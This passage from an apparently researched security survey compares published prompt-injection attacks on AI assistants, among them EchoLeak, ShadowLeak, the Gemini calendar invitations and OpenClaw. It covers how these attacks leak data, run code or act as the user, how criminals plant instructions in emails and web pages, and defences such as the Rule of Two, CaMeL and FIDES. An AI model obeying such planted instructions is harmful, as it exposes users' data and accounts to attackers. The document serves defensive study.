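These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the models, the wording of the invitations and the users' requests all differed. The closest to a controlled comparison is in Nassi and colleagues' study, where similar invitations reached related Google products. Gemini's calendar tools let the invitations delete meetings, its smart-home tools let them turn on the boiler, and its ability to open other apps on Android phones let them stream video through Zoom.

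Malicious emails have had an even wider range of effects. In EchoLeak and GeminiJack, the application could load images from addresses the model had written, so data leaked when it displayed the reply. In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT could open web addresses, so OpenAI's servers sent the data out. The OpenClaw agent in Varonis's test could send email, and it replied to the attacker with the customer records. In the OpenClaw mail case, the agent could save files and restart the program that loaded them, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

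A flaw in AgenticMail, software that connects AI agents to email, had a similar cause. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports in *CVE-2026-57495* that an outside email to a particular inbox made the software resume the owner's session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software also turned off the session's permission prompts and put the sender's text into the model's input. The session could run commands and change files with the owner's privileges.

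Another part of AgenticMail checked that a message came from the owner before acting on it. The same check here would have kept strangers' messages out of the session, and keeping the permission prompts on would have let the owner refuse a command. The developers fixed the flaw in later versions.

### The main cases compared

The next table lists what each attack used. Some of the assistants had other abilities that the attack didn't need.

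| Case | Trigger | What it could read | What it could write | Route out | Code | Approval step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and GeminiJack | Question | Work email and files | Its reply | Image in the reply | None | None | Data leak |
| ShadowLeak | Question | Gmail | Its report | Web address opened by OpenAI's server | None | None | Data leak |
| ZombieAgent, memory version | Shared file, then later messages | Gmail and memory | Memory | Web addresses opened by OpenAI's server | None | None | Repeated leaks |
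| ReLeak, saved file | Question | Text Copilot was processing | New files | Link followed by Microsoft's servers | None | None reported | Data leak |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Question | Text Copilot was processing | A program | Network connection from the sandbox | In a sandbox | None reported | Code in a sandbox and a data leak |
| Miggo's calendar attack | Question | Calendar | New events | Event that others could read | None | None | Data leak |
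| Gemini invitations | Question | Calendar and email | Events, devices and phone apps | Phone's browser and Zoom | None | None for these actions | Actions as the user and data leaks |
| Varonis's email test | Probably arrival | Business mailbox | Outgoing email | Outgoing email | None | None | Data sent as the user |
| Comet, local files | Request to handle a meeting | Files on the computer | Nothing | Web address | None | Late warning in one run | Data leak |
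| Comet, 1Password | Request to handle a meeting | Password vault | Account password | Web address | None | None reported | Account takeover |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Request for an inbox summary | Gmail and Drive | Sharing settings | Included shared Drive files | None | User approved a broad plan | Account takeovers |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Request to handle events | Calendar and the user's files | The user's files | Not needed | On the user's computer | Permission given in advance | Code on the computer |
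| OpenClaw mail case | Arrival | Email and the user's files | The user's files | Not needed | On the user's computer | None | Code on the computer |

This section estimates which single permission mattered most in each attack by imagining the same attack without it. These estimates are judgements, since nobody reran the attacks with that permission removed.

| Case | Permission to remove | What the same attack could still do |
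|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and GeminiJack | Loading outside images in a reply | Mislead the user |
| ShadowLeak | Opening new web addresses while reading mail | Mislead the user |
| ZombieAgent, memory version | Opening web addresses | Put false information in memory |
| ReLeak, saved file | Creating files while answering a question | Mislead the user |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Running code while answering a question | Mislead the user |
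| Miggo's calendar attack | Creating events | Mislead the user |
| Gemini invitations | Controlling devices and other apps | Add or delete meetings |
| Varonis's email test | Emailing new addresses | Send harmful messages to existing contacts |
| Comet, local files | Reading files on the computer | Leak data from sites where the user is logged in |
| Comet, 1Password | Using the unlocked vault | Misuse other sites where the user is logged in |
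| Claude's Chrome extension | Using the user's logins | Mislead the user, though it couldn't read the inbox either |
| Claude Desktop Extensions | Running commands without asking | Change the calendar, if the connector allows it |
| OpenClaw mail case | Using tools in sessions started by email | Mislead the owner |

In ten of the 13 rows, the assistant could have done what the user asked without the permission. For example, Gemini doesn't need to create an event to tell a user whether they are free on Saturday. Two of the three exceptions are clear: Varonis's agent had to answer email, and Claude's Chrome extension needed the user's login to read the inbox. ZombieAgent is a less clear exception, because its victims might at any time ask ChatGPT to look something up online.

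A browser agent is useless if it can't open web addresses, so its developer has to restrict its access to private data instead. Perplexity did this when it blocked Comet from opening local files, but Comet could still use the sites where the user was logged in.

The estimates also assume that the attacker doesn't change plan, which favors the defender, particularly with Copilot. Removing its ability to run code would have stopped ReLeak's sandbox attack, but the attacker could have sent the same data out through an image or a saved file. Removing one permission reduces the worst possible damage only if no other permission allows the same damage.

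These tables include only successful attacks that were published. Researchers rarely write up failed attacks, and an attack that makes a summary slightly misleading attracts less attention than one that opens a window. Serious outcomes are therefore probably much more common in the tables than among attempts in general. The 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues analyse have the same limitation, because they chose "prominent" studies and incidents.

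Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw assistant that did not reveal its secret despite about 6,000 emails had instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files or run commands because of an email. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in the successful OpenClaw mail case. The tables therefore show how bad an attack can be, but they can't be used to estimate how often an attack with the same permissions would succeed.

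### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule for spotting dangerous combinations of permissions is to check whether an assistant has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

Willison published the rule on 16 June, a few days after EchoLeak became public. He lists 14 earlier examples from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave and keeping the other two ingredients in place. Microsoft and OpenAI later fixed several of the flaws in the table in much the same way.

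A single tool can supply all three ingredients. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish proposed changes containing the private code.

More often, users assemble the combination themselves by connecting tools from different developers. Each developer may have built a reasonable tool without knowing what else the user would install. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination, because no vendor can check every set of tools users might combine.

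Every data leak in the table fits the trifecta, including those that left through a calendar event or an email. But the trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who wants to turn on a boiler needs an assistant that reads outside content and controls the boiler, but doesn't need private data or a way to send data out. Code execution likewise requires only outside content and something that can run the code. The OpenClaw mail attack could have worked on a new computer with an empty mailbox, and the attacker could then have used that computer to send spam.

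In practice, most assistants that can run commands would still meet the trifecta's conditions, because a command can usually read files and contact a server. The gap matters most when someone removes the private data and assumes the remaining permissions are harmless.

In *ASTELD*, a comparison of AI agent platforms, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) widen the third ingredient to include the ability to "act upon external services". Their version covers the boiler's controls but still requires access to private data, so it only partly solves the problem. They describe prompt injection in such a system as a way around authorisation, because an attacker with no right to use a service can act through an assistant that has that right.

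### Routes out that developers missed

The third ingredient is a way to send data out, and it is the hardest to list in full. Willison calls the ways a tool can do this "almost limitless", and attacks since then support his claim.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, as Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. These messages could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker's server. This risk is easy to miss because only the user receives the messages.

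OneDrive made that leak more serious because it could create download links that worked without a further login. Such a link is short enough to fit in an image address and would let the attacker download a whole file. The user had to open the agent's message, so this route, unlike EchoLeak, wasn't zero-click.

A product can block data leaks through one feature but still allow them through another. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini sent a user's saved information and location to an outside server without asking for confirmation. Google's protections against leaks through images did not apply to Gemini's browsing tool. Google has since fixed this flaw.

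A developer who misses a way for data to leave may count only two of the trifecta's three ingredients and conclude that the assistant is safe. The trifecta is sound in these cases, but applying it requires a complete list of what the assistant and the software around it can do. That list changes as products gain features and users change their sharing settings.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and on a rule with a similar name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It concerns three properties:

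- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a setting or the position of a window. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

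Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail. A developer could remove property A by letting the bot read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment. To restrict C, the developer could let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

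The last choice is usually the most practical for a real mailbox. An assistant that ignored unknown senders would miss emails from new clients, and one without access to private mail would have little to do.

A research agent can more easily give up property B. Meta suggests running the agent's browser without the user's logins, so that an attacker who plants instructions can steal little of value. The agent can also change its permissions during a task. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files. It has still read the attacker's text, but it can no longer send the files anywhere.

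Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because property C covers harmful changes as well as leaks. He also considered it the best practical advice available, given that human attackers had beaten all 12 defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

But Willison then objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm without seeing private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much.

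This answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as sensitive. Most people would include a boiler or a password manager but might leave out a work calendar, although Miggo's attack used one to leak private meetings. Under a strict reading, all 13 cases in the tables had all three properties. EchoLeak has all three only if the developer recognises that displaying an image is external communication, and the trifecta has the same counting problem.

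The rule restricts code execution more than Meta spells out. An assistant that can run commands on the user's computer without a sandbox has both B and C through that one permission, because commands can open private files and change them. The rule therefore requires either keeping outside content away from the assistant or supervising it. In the OpenClaw mail session, the assistant received outside content and was not supervised.

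In the Claude Desktop case, permission was given in advance. That doesn't seem to meet Meta's requirement for supervision, because nobody was checking the particular command.

An attack can also succeed when the assistant does ask for approval. Claude's Chrome extension asked its user, who approved a plan too broad to reveal the attack. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings without reading them. Products are also moving away from asking people about every action. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, noted that Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Meta's rule would let a reliable automated check replace a person, but Anthropic warns that its own check can miss risky actions.

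The Rule of Two applies to a single session, but a new session removes the attacker's text from the model's input only if the application hasn't saved any of it. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT's memory saved some of that text. A developer using the rule would need to treat such a memory as untrusted input, even if the new conversation contains only the user's own words.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. An assistant that reads email and private files but can't act still has A and B, so planted instructions can distort its answers. Meta treats misinformation as a less serious outcome. That is usually fair for a meeting summary, but less so when someone bases a medical or financial decision on the answer.

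### Do useful assistants need all these permissions?

A common objection is that people want assistants because they combine these abilities. An assistant that handles email has to read strangers' messages, look up private information and send replies. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says that agents companies already use often have all three abilities. Roy Paz of LayerX told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem was a "classic catch-22", since people must give these tools deep access to sensitive data to get the benefits.

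OpenClaw is the strongest example. Li and colleagues argue that its most serious weaknesses came from the features that made it easy for non-technical users, including control through ordinary chat apps, a single program with access to the whole system, and an open marketplace for skills. None of the eight platforms they compared both ran mainly on the user's own machine and offered the level of security a large company would expect. This suggests that doing both is difficult, though eight platforms are too few to show that it's impossible.

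The objection is weaker when applied to one task at a time. Someone may want an assistant to summarise mail in the morning, send invoices at noon and rename files in the evening, but the morning summary doesn't need permission to send or rename anything. In most of the published attacks, the user's request didn't require the permission that allowed the damage. Removing that permission would have caused some inconvenience when the user later wanted it back.

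Radware recommends that companies use separate service accounts for reading and acting, and that they start with assistants that can only read, then allow supervised actions after a security review. Permissions can also be narrower than "read" and "write". For example, a calendar assistant could create private events but not shared ones, and an email assistant could reply to existing contacts but not write to new addresses.

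LayerX goes further in the Claude Desktop case and argues that calendar data should never pass automatically to a tool that runs local code unless the user has given informed consent at least once. A programmer might reasonably use a calendar entry to start a nightly backup, but could approve that backup program in advance without letting every future calendar entry run any command.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system, but doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take there. For example, a user who connects Gmail gives the assistant a credential for the mailbox, but few users would think they had also agreed to let it send their customer list to anyone who asks.

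These answers don't work for every assistant. A customer-service agent that answers strangers overnight needs outside content, private records and outgoing email in the same task, and nobody is available to approve its messages. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two fits such background work poorly. The company running the agent can still restrict it to the verified customer's account and to replies sent to the address on file. Planted instructions might then produce a wrong or embarrassing reply, but they couldn't send the rest of the customer database to a stranger.

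## What criminals have been seen doing

Researchers carried out every attack compared in the previous section, mostly against their own accounts or test systems. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not whether any criminal has tried it.

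Planted instructions found in real messages and web pages are evidence of what criminals are doing, though confirmed losses would be the strongest evidence. Researchers have counted more than 15,000 such instructions on web pages, but almost none tried to steal data. Security companies have also described a small number of email campaigns, many of them aimed at spam filters rather than assistants. None of the studies, company reports and news articles discussed so far or in the rest of this section documents a zero-click theft from an assistant's user.

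### Planted instructions on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most thorough count of planted instructions on web pages, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). Their search for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions returned 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted through the matches and kept 12,075, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

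That is about eight pages in every million. An assistant that read 100 random pages from the sample each day would come across one about every three and a half years. But people don't browse at random, and an attacker can try to target particular people with a page.

The researchers found another 3,312 planted instructions by searching for suspicious phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers and devices on the internet. Because the search was targeted, these extra cases help show what people want from planted instructions, but not how common such instructions are. The table covers all 15,387 instructions, and the shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several aims.

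| Aim | Instructions | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Produce random numbers or other nonsense |
| Protect content | 4,093 | 27% | Don't reuse personal information or copyrighted text |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 20% | Give a reply that reveals an AI is filling in the form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task and do something else |
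| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Promote a product, website or job candidate |
| Extract data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and only four targeted secrets. Attempts to influence AI search were far more common, including 1,040 instructions that promoted a product or other content, 542 that told the model to cite a particular source, and 346 that tried to insert the kind of links website owners use to improve their search ranking.

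Khodayari and colleagues have no category for harmless instructions. Instructions that protect content or identify bots come closest to harmless, since they would normally do no more to an assistant's user than spoil a summary. The researchers class disruption as offensive, but much of it probably has the same defensive purpose. Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, and the usual targets were programs that copy web pages in bulk. Someone who adds text to their own website to make an AI produce nonsense is more likely to be annoyed with AI companies than to be a criminal. A smaller group of 157 instructions was more hostile. These were meant to make the system run commands, some of which would delete files or databases, and they could do real damage if an assistant had access to a shell.

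The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These results may understate the threat from skilled attackers. A search for known phrases finds crude attacks. In the study, 99% of the instructions openly tried to replace the model's task, partly because the search was for phrases that do so. Such a search might well have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a note to a colleague. The pages are also more than a year old.

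There have been some signs of growth since then. According to Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion*, Google's researchers scan two to three billion web pages a month and saw malicious planted instructions increase 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If these were about as rare at the start as in Khodayari and colleagues' sample, they would still be very rare. But some were meant to start payments, which is much closer to theft than asking for random numbers. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had also found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments.

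### Emails aimed at security filters

Email has no public archive comparable to Common Crawl's archive of the web. Only mail providers and security companies can see large amounts of incoming mail, so nearly all the evidence comes from businesses that sell protection.

Reports suggest that criminals have mostly aimed planted instructions at the AI models that check email for threats. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that supposedly contained an invoice from Booking.com. It included hidden instructions for any language model reading it to classify the email as harmless. Scholten and Filar's *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) reports that attempts to get a harmless verdict from security tools made up almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security,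 was seeing in real attacks.

Criminals have also planted instructions for AI systems outside email. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes planted instructions found on live web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* mentions one of Unit 42's discoveries, a scam page with hidden text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* reported that a hacking group had put text in its malware to interfere with the AI tools defenders use to study code.

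A filter is in some ways an easier target than an assistant. It reads every message on arrival, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask a question. Fooling it also helps ordinary phishing emails get through, and criminals already know how to make money from those.

Some hidden text in emails is there to mislead filters, not to instruct assistants. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reported that the email-security company Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing attacks that used large amounts of hidden, harmless text this way. Microsoft (2026), which searches its customers' email for planted instructions, notes that one way of hiding instructions from readers can also hide suspicious keywords from filters. A count of emails with hidden text would therefore greatly overstate the number of attacks on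 assistants.

### Emails written for both the person and the assistant

Barracuda reported in its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in ordinary-looking emails. On 7 October 2026, the company described a campaign in more detail. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the email looked like internal correspondence, with the same address as sender and recipient, and its public-sector domain helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

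The email had a password-protected attachment and gave the reader the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware. The email also had hidden instructions for the assistant to present the message as genuine or urgent. A user who had ignored the email might then see it recommended in an inbox summary.

The attack began without a click, and the assistant needed permission only to read mail. But the serious damage depended on the person opening the attachment, so this was a phishing attack with a zero-click first step. Removing the hidden text before it reached the model, as Barracuda recommends, would have prevented that step.

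Barracuda analysed one campaign and didn't say how widespread it was. Its other examples include an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority in its summary. An employee who acted on the summary could send money to the attacker. Mascellino calls these real-world examples but mentions no victims or losses.

Other coverage in October adds little evidence. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), a Malwarebytes post, retells Barracuda's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does quote a good explanation of why the method might work. The software developer Apollo Raines says people have learned to distrust email but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant." KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* warns that planted instructions can get past an assistant's guardrails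 and compromise the data in an inbox, but it describes what could happen rather than recorded attacks.

A separate campaign that Sublime Security saw on 22 October provides better support. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that sent financial controllers fake invoices for around $88,000. The senders posed as executives of the recipient's own company, invented earlier replies so that the conversation looked established, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained hidden instructions for any assistant that summarises mail or acts on it. An assistant that could only summarise might make the invoice look more convincing, while one with access to payments could do more harm.

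Two companies have found planted instructions for email assistants in separate campaigns, which makes the general claim more credible. But neither confirms the other's campaign, and both sell email security. Sublime Security had published company news about stopping prompt injection in email the day before it saw the invoices. The timing is no reason to think Sublime invented the campaign, but a company that has just started promoting a defence has an incentive to look for the attack and publicise what it finds.

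### Tools for sale

Several articles in August 2026 reported that criminals were building tools for these attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and Cybersecurity Dive both relied on Proofpoint's research, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Proofpoint found adverts on closed criminal forums for programs that plant instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. In one example, the description in a calendar invitation looked like an agenda but contained instructions for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Criminals were also planning to put instructions in online adverts, where a browser agent might read them on an otherwise legitimate site.

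The invitation uses the same entry route as the attacks on Gemini and Comet, so the idea has spread beyond researchers. It is less clear how well the products work. Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would process the text in one of the PDF files, because of where the tool had put it. An assistant could follow the invitation's instructions only if it could find files and upload them without the user's approval.

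Cybersecurity Dive reported that Proofpoint had found no attacks that used the tools and thought criminals were still exploring and testing. This is fairly believable because Proofpoint sells email security and would benefit from a more alarming conclusion. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, the AI-security specialist Steve Wilson said he had seen experiments and tools for sale, but no evidence that this was yet "a routine, large-scale email attack technique". The email campaigns that Barracuda and Sublime Security described became public later, in October, and show that some criminals have moved from testing to sending attacks, though not necessarily with these tools.

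### Why there are no confirmed thefts

Microsoft and Cato reported no criminal use of EchoLeak or the ReLeak flaws. The OECD entry mentions thefts through ZombieAgent, but no public evidence supports this. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that such thefts are rare or that they go unreported.

Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This probably explains much of the gap. A phishing email can work on anyone who reads it, whatever software they use. A zero-click attack needs a victim with a suitable assistant, a request that makes the assistant read the email, and a model that follows the instructions in the email. In the OpenClaw mail case, each of the two models needed its own version of the email. The provider can also undo months of an attacker's work by blocking one method of attack for all its customers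 at once.

Barracuda and Sublime Security both found planted instructions appearing first as an addition to ordinary fraud. This would probably happen if the effort required were the main reason for the lack of zero-click thefts, because a criminal who is already sending a phishing email can add hidden text with almost no extra work.

Victims may also be unable to tell what happened. EchoLeak left little trace beyond a request for an image, and ShadowLeak sent the data out from OpenAI's servers. Someone whose password leaked this way might find out only when a thief used it weeks later, and would probably blame phishing or malware. Many data leaks could stay hidden for these reasons, but attacks that send messages, move money or run programs leave more traces. If criminals often used assistants for such attacks, some cases would probably have become known.

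Providers are better placed to look for these attacks, but they have little commercial reason to publicise what they find. OpenAI's comment on ShadowLeak, for example, didn't mention any search for earlier attacks. Still, several companies would struggle to keep a large number of thefts secret, because customers and outside investigators would discover some of them.

Zero-click theft from assistants is therefore probably uncommon, and the best explanation for why it hasn't become a mass crime is that criminals have easier methods. That explanation applies much less to spies. A spy who wants one diplomat's mailbox can spend months on an email that only has to work once, and gains a lot from a theft that leaves almost no trace on the victim's computer.

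## Limits on what an assistant may do after reading outside content

Training and filters make planted instructions less likely to work, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a carefully written email. Other defences limit the harm when a model does obey them, by using ordinary software outside the model to restrict what the assistant can do. Meta's Rule of Two applies such restrictions to a whole session, while other designs apply them to individual steps in the hope of keeping the assistant more useful.

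Suppose a user writes, "Answer the supplier's email about invoice 212 and tell them when we'll pay." The payment date is in the company's accounts. The email contains a genuine question, followed by planted instructions to send the latest bank statement to an outside address. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads the email also chooses the next tool call, so the instructions can make it send a second email with the statement attached.

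### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models. The planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a short program before anything opens the email. For the supplier's email, the program might have four steps:

1. Find the supplier's latest email about invoice 212.
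2. Have the reading model write out the supplier's question.
3. Look up the payment date for invoice 212 in the accounts.
4. Send a reply with the date to the supplier's address in the user's contacts.

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs these steps. The reading model processes the email but can't call any tools. It may well follow the planted instructions, but it can only return text to step 2. None of the steps sends a bank statement, and the email can't add a step that does.

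The email can still change the values that pass between steps. For example, if the plan had taken the reply address from the email's text, the attacker could have supplied a different one. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from and checks it against a policy before running a tool. A policy might forbid sending anything from the accounts to an address that appears only in an email's text.

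*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains why this design is harder to use for an agent that works by looking at a screen. A planner that can't see the page can't predict whether a cookie notice will cover it, so the plan needs a branch for each possibility. The paper's plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for tasks that used ordinary tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

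Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack it, which they call branch steering. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, an advert that looks like one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The agent still follows its plan, but the attacker influences which part of the plan it follows. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because the software can't determine whether a click at a certain point on the screen will, for example, log the user in or delete a file.

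### Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the other lists who may read it.

When the assistant combines data, the result is labeled untrusted if any part was untrusted, and a person may read the result only if they may read every part. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla can read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, only Ben and Carla can read a summary of both.

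Before each tool call, software checks the labels against two basic policies. An action with real consequences, such as sending an email, must not depend on untrusted data, and data may go only to people on its list of readers. Developers can relax the first policy for particular details, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing the message to be based on untrusted text.

FIDES chooses one action at a time, so its planner might need the email's contents. The software stores the text and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner can pass that name to a separate model with no tools, which writes the reply. Since the planner has not read the supplier's email, its decision to send a reply still counts as trusted. If the planner opens the text, the first policy stops it from sending anything afterwards.

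If the planner needs to know a little about the email, such as whether the supplier wants a date or a copy of the invoice, the separate model can answer yes or no, or pick from a short list. An attacker might change the answer, but an answer that short can't contain an instruction about bank statements.

The second policy would stop a reply containing the bank statement, because the supplier isn't on the statement's list of readers. If the accounts have the same list, it would also stop a reply containing the payment date, even though the user asked to send it. Costa and colleagues note that a developer could drop this policy and rely on the first, assuming that the user intended any decision based only on trusted data.

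The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using agents. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the policies switched on. This result partly reflects the set-up, since the researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks use. A real company would have to label its data correctly without knowing where an attack will appear.

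Averaged over the benchmark's four areas, the policies halved the share of tasks the ordinary agent completed, from 84% to 42%. FIDES completed 50% with the policies on. Its lead over the ordinary agent grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that was better at working with text hidden from it.

### Taking tools away

A simpler defence is to remove tools that the task doesn't need. In a method called Tool Filter, a model reads the user's request and selects the necessary tools before the assistant sees any outside content. Costa and colleagues found that this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. For the supplier's email, the filter could remove the tools for deleting files or changing the calendar, but it would have to keep the tool for sending email, which is all the attacker needs besides access to the statement.

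Software can instead remove tools after the assistant has read something from outside. After opening the supplier's email, the assistant could still write a draft, but the user would have to send it. The ordinary agent with FIDES's policies works in much the same way, so its results suggest how much less an assistant could do under this restriction. It completed 37% of office tasks, down from 75%, and 20% of tasks in the messaging app Slack, down from 93%. Many of those tasks require reading something and then acting on it.

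*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defense that lets the assistant keep its tools but shows the model less of the text they return. Before a tool call, the model states what data it expects and in what format, such as an invoice number and a date. A separate step then extracts only those items from the result, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. If the task needs a whole email, the software first checks whether the email's text makes a model call a tool, and if so can delete the part responsible.

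Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average with both steps in place. There were 0.2 to 1 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks, compared with 3 to 6 for Tool Filter. But Yu and colleagues used only three standard forms of attack. A model also still reads the attacker's text to extract the data, so an attacker who knows about that step could write text designed to exploit it. The check could also delete a supplier's genuine request for a copy of the invoice, because that request should lead to a tool call too.

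### What newer tests found

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), published in November, is the most useful recent comparison. It tests CaMeL and three similar defences on 15 open models, with 13,935 attacks on each defence, and adds a new design.

| Defence | What restricts the assistant | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
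| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions written by the model | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls written by the model | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | An expected sequence of calls and a checklist, both written by the model | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program written by the model, plus fixed policies | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
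| CapLite | Fixed rules based on the tools' descriptions | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks in normal use and needed more than three times as many tokens. Many of its failures were unrelated to security. On eight of the models, more than 15% of the final programs wouldn't run. On one, the figure was 68% because the model returned no program.

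Thirteen of the 15 models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, so these results apply more to an assistant running on a laptop than to a leading commercial one. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of unusable programs fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, but Xu and colleagues found no clear trend across all 15. In two families, the larger models were also easier to attack when they wrote their own permissions.

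CapLite avoids that problem by having ordinary software handle the rules rather than the model. The planner decides on every change before the assistant reads any outside content. The software then allows an email only if its recipient exactly matches something the user typed or has confirmed. The user in the example wrote "the supplier", so CapLite would ask them to confirm the address. Such questions counted as failures in the tests, but they accounted for only about a tenth of the failed tasks. Poor planning by the small models caused far more.

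CapLite doesn't restrict the text of the reply, and planted instructions can still affect what the assistant looks up. If the attacker is the supplier, or has taken over the supplier's account, the assistant could include the bank statement in a reply to an address the user has approved. FIDES's list of readers covers this case. CapLite's perfect score therefore applies to a narrower guarantee than it might seem, and other researchers have had little time to attack the design.

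A smaller test in *The Devil is in the Context* gave similar results for CaMeL. On newly written attack cases, Chang and colleagues found that 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks. One of the filters they tried let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter. However, filters tend to do worse once attackers adapt to them.

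According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 33 of 41 published defences need extra computing, and 18 rely heavily on another language model. The survey also found that most of the defences can't support tasks in which the right next step depends on what the outside content says.

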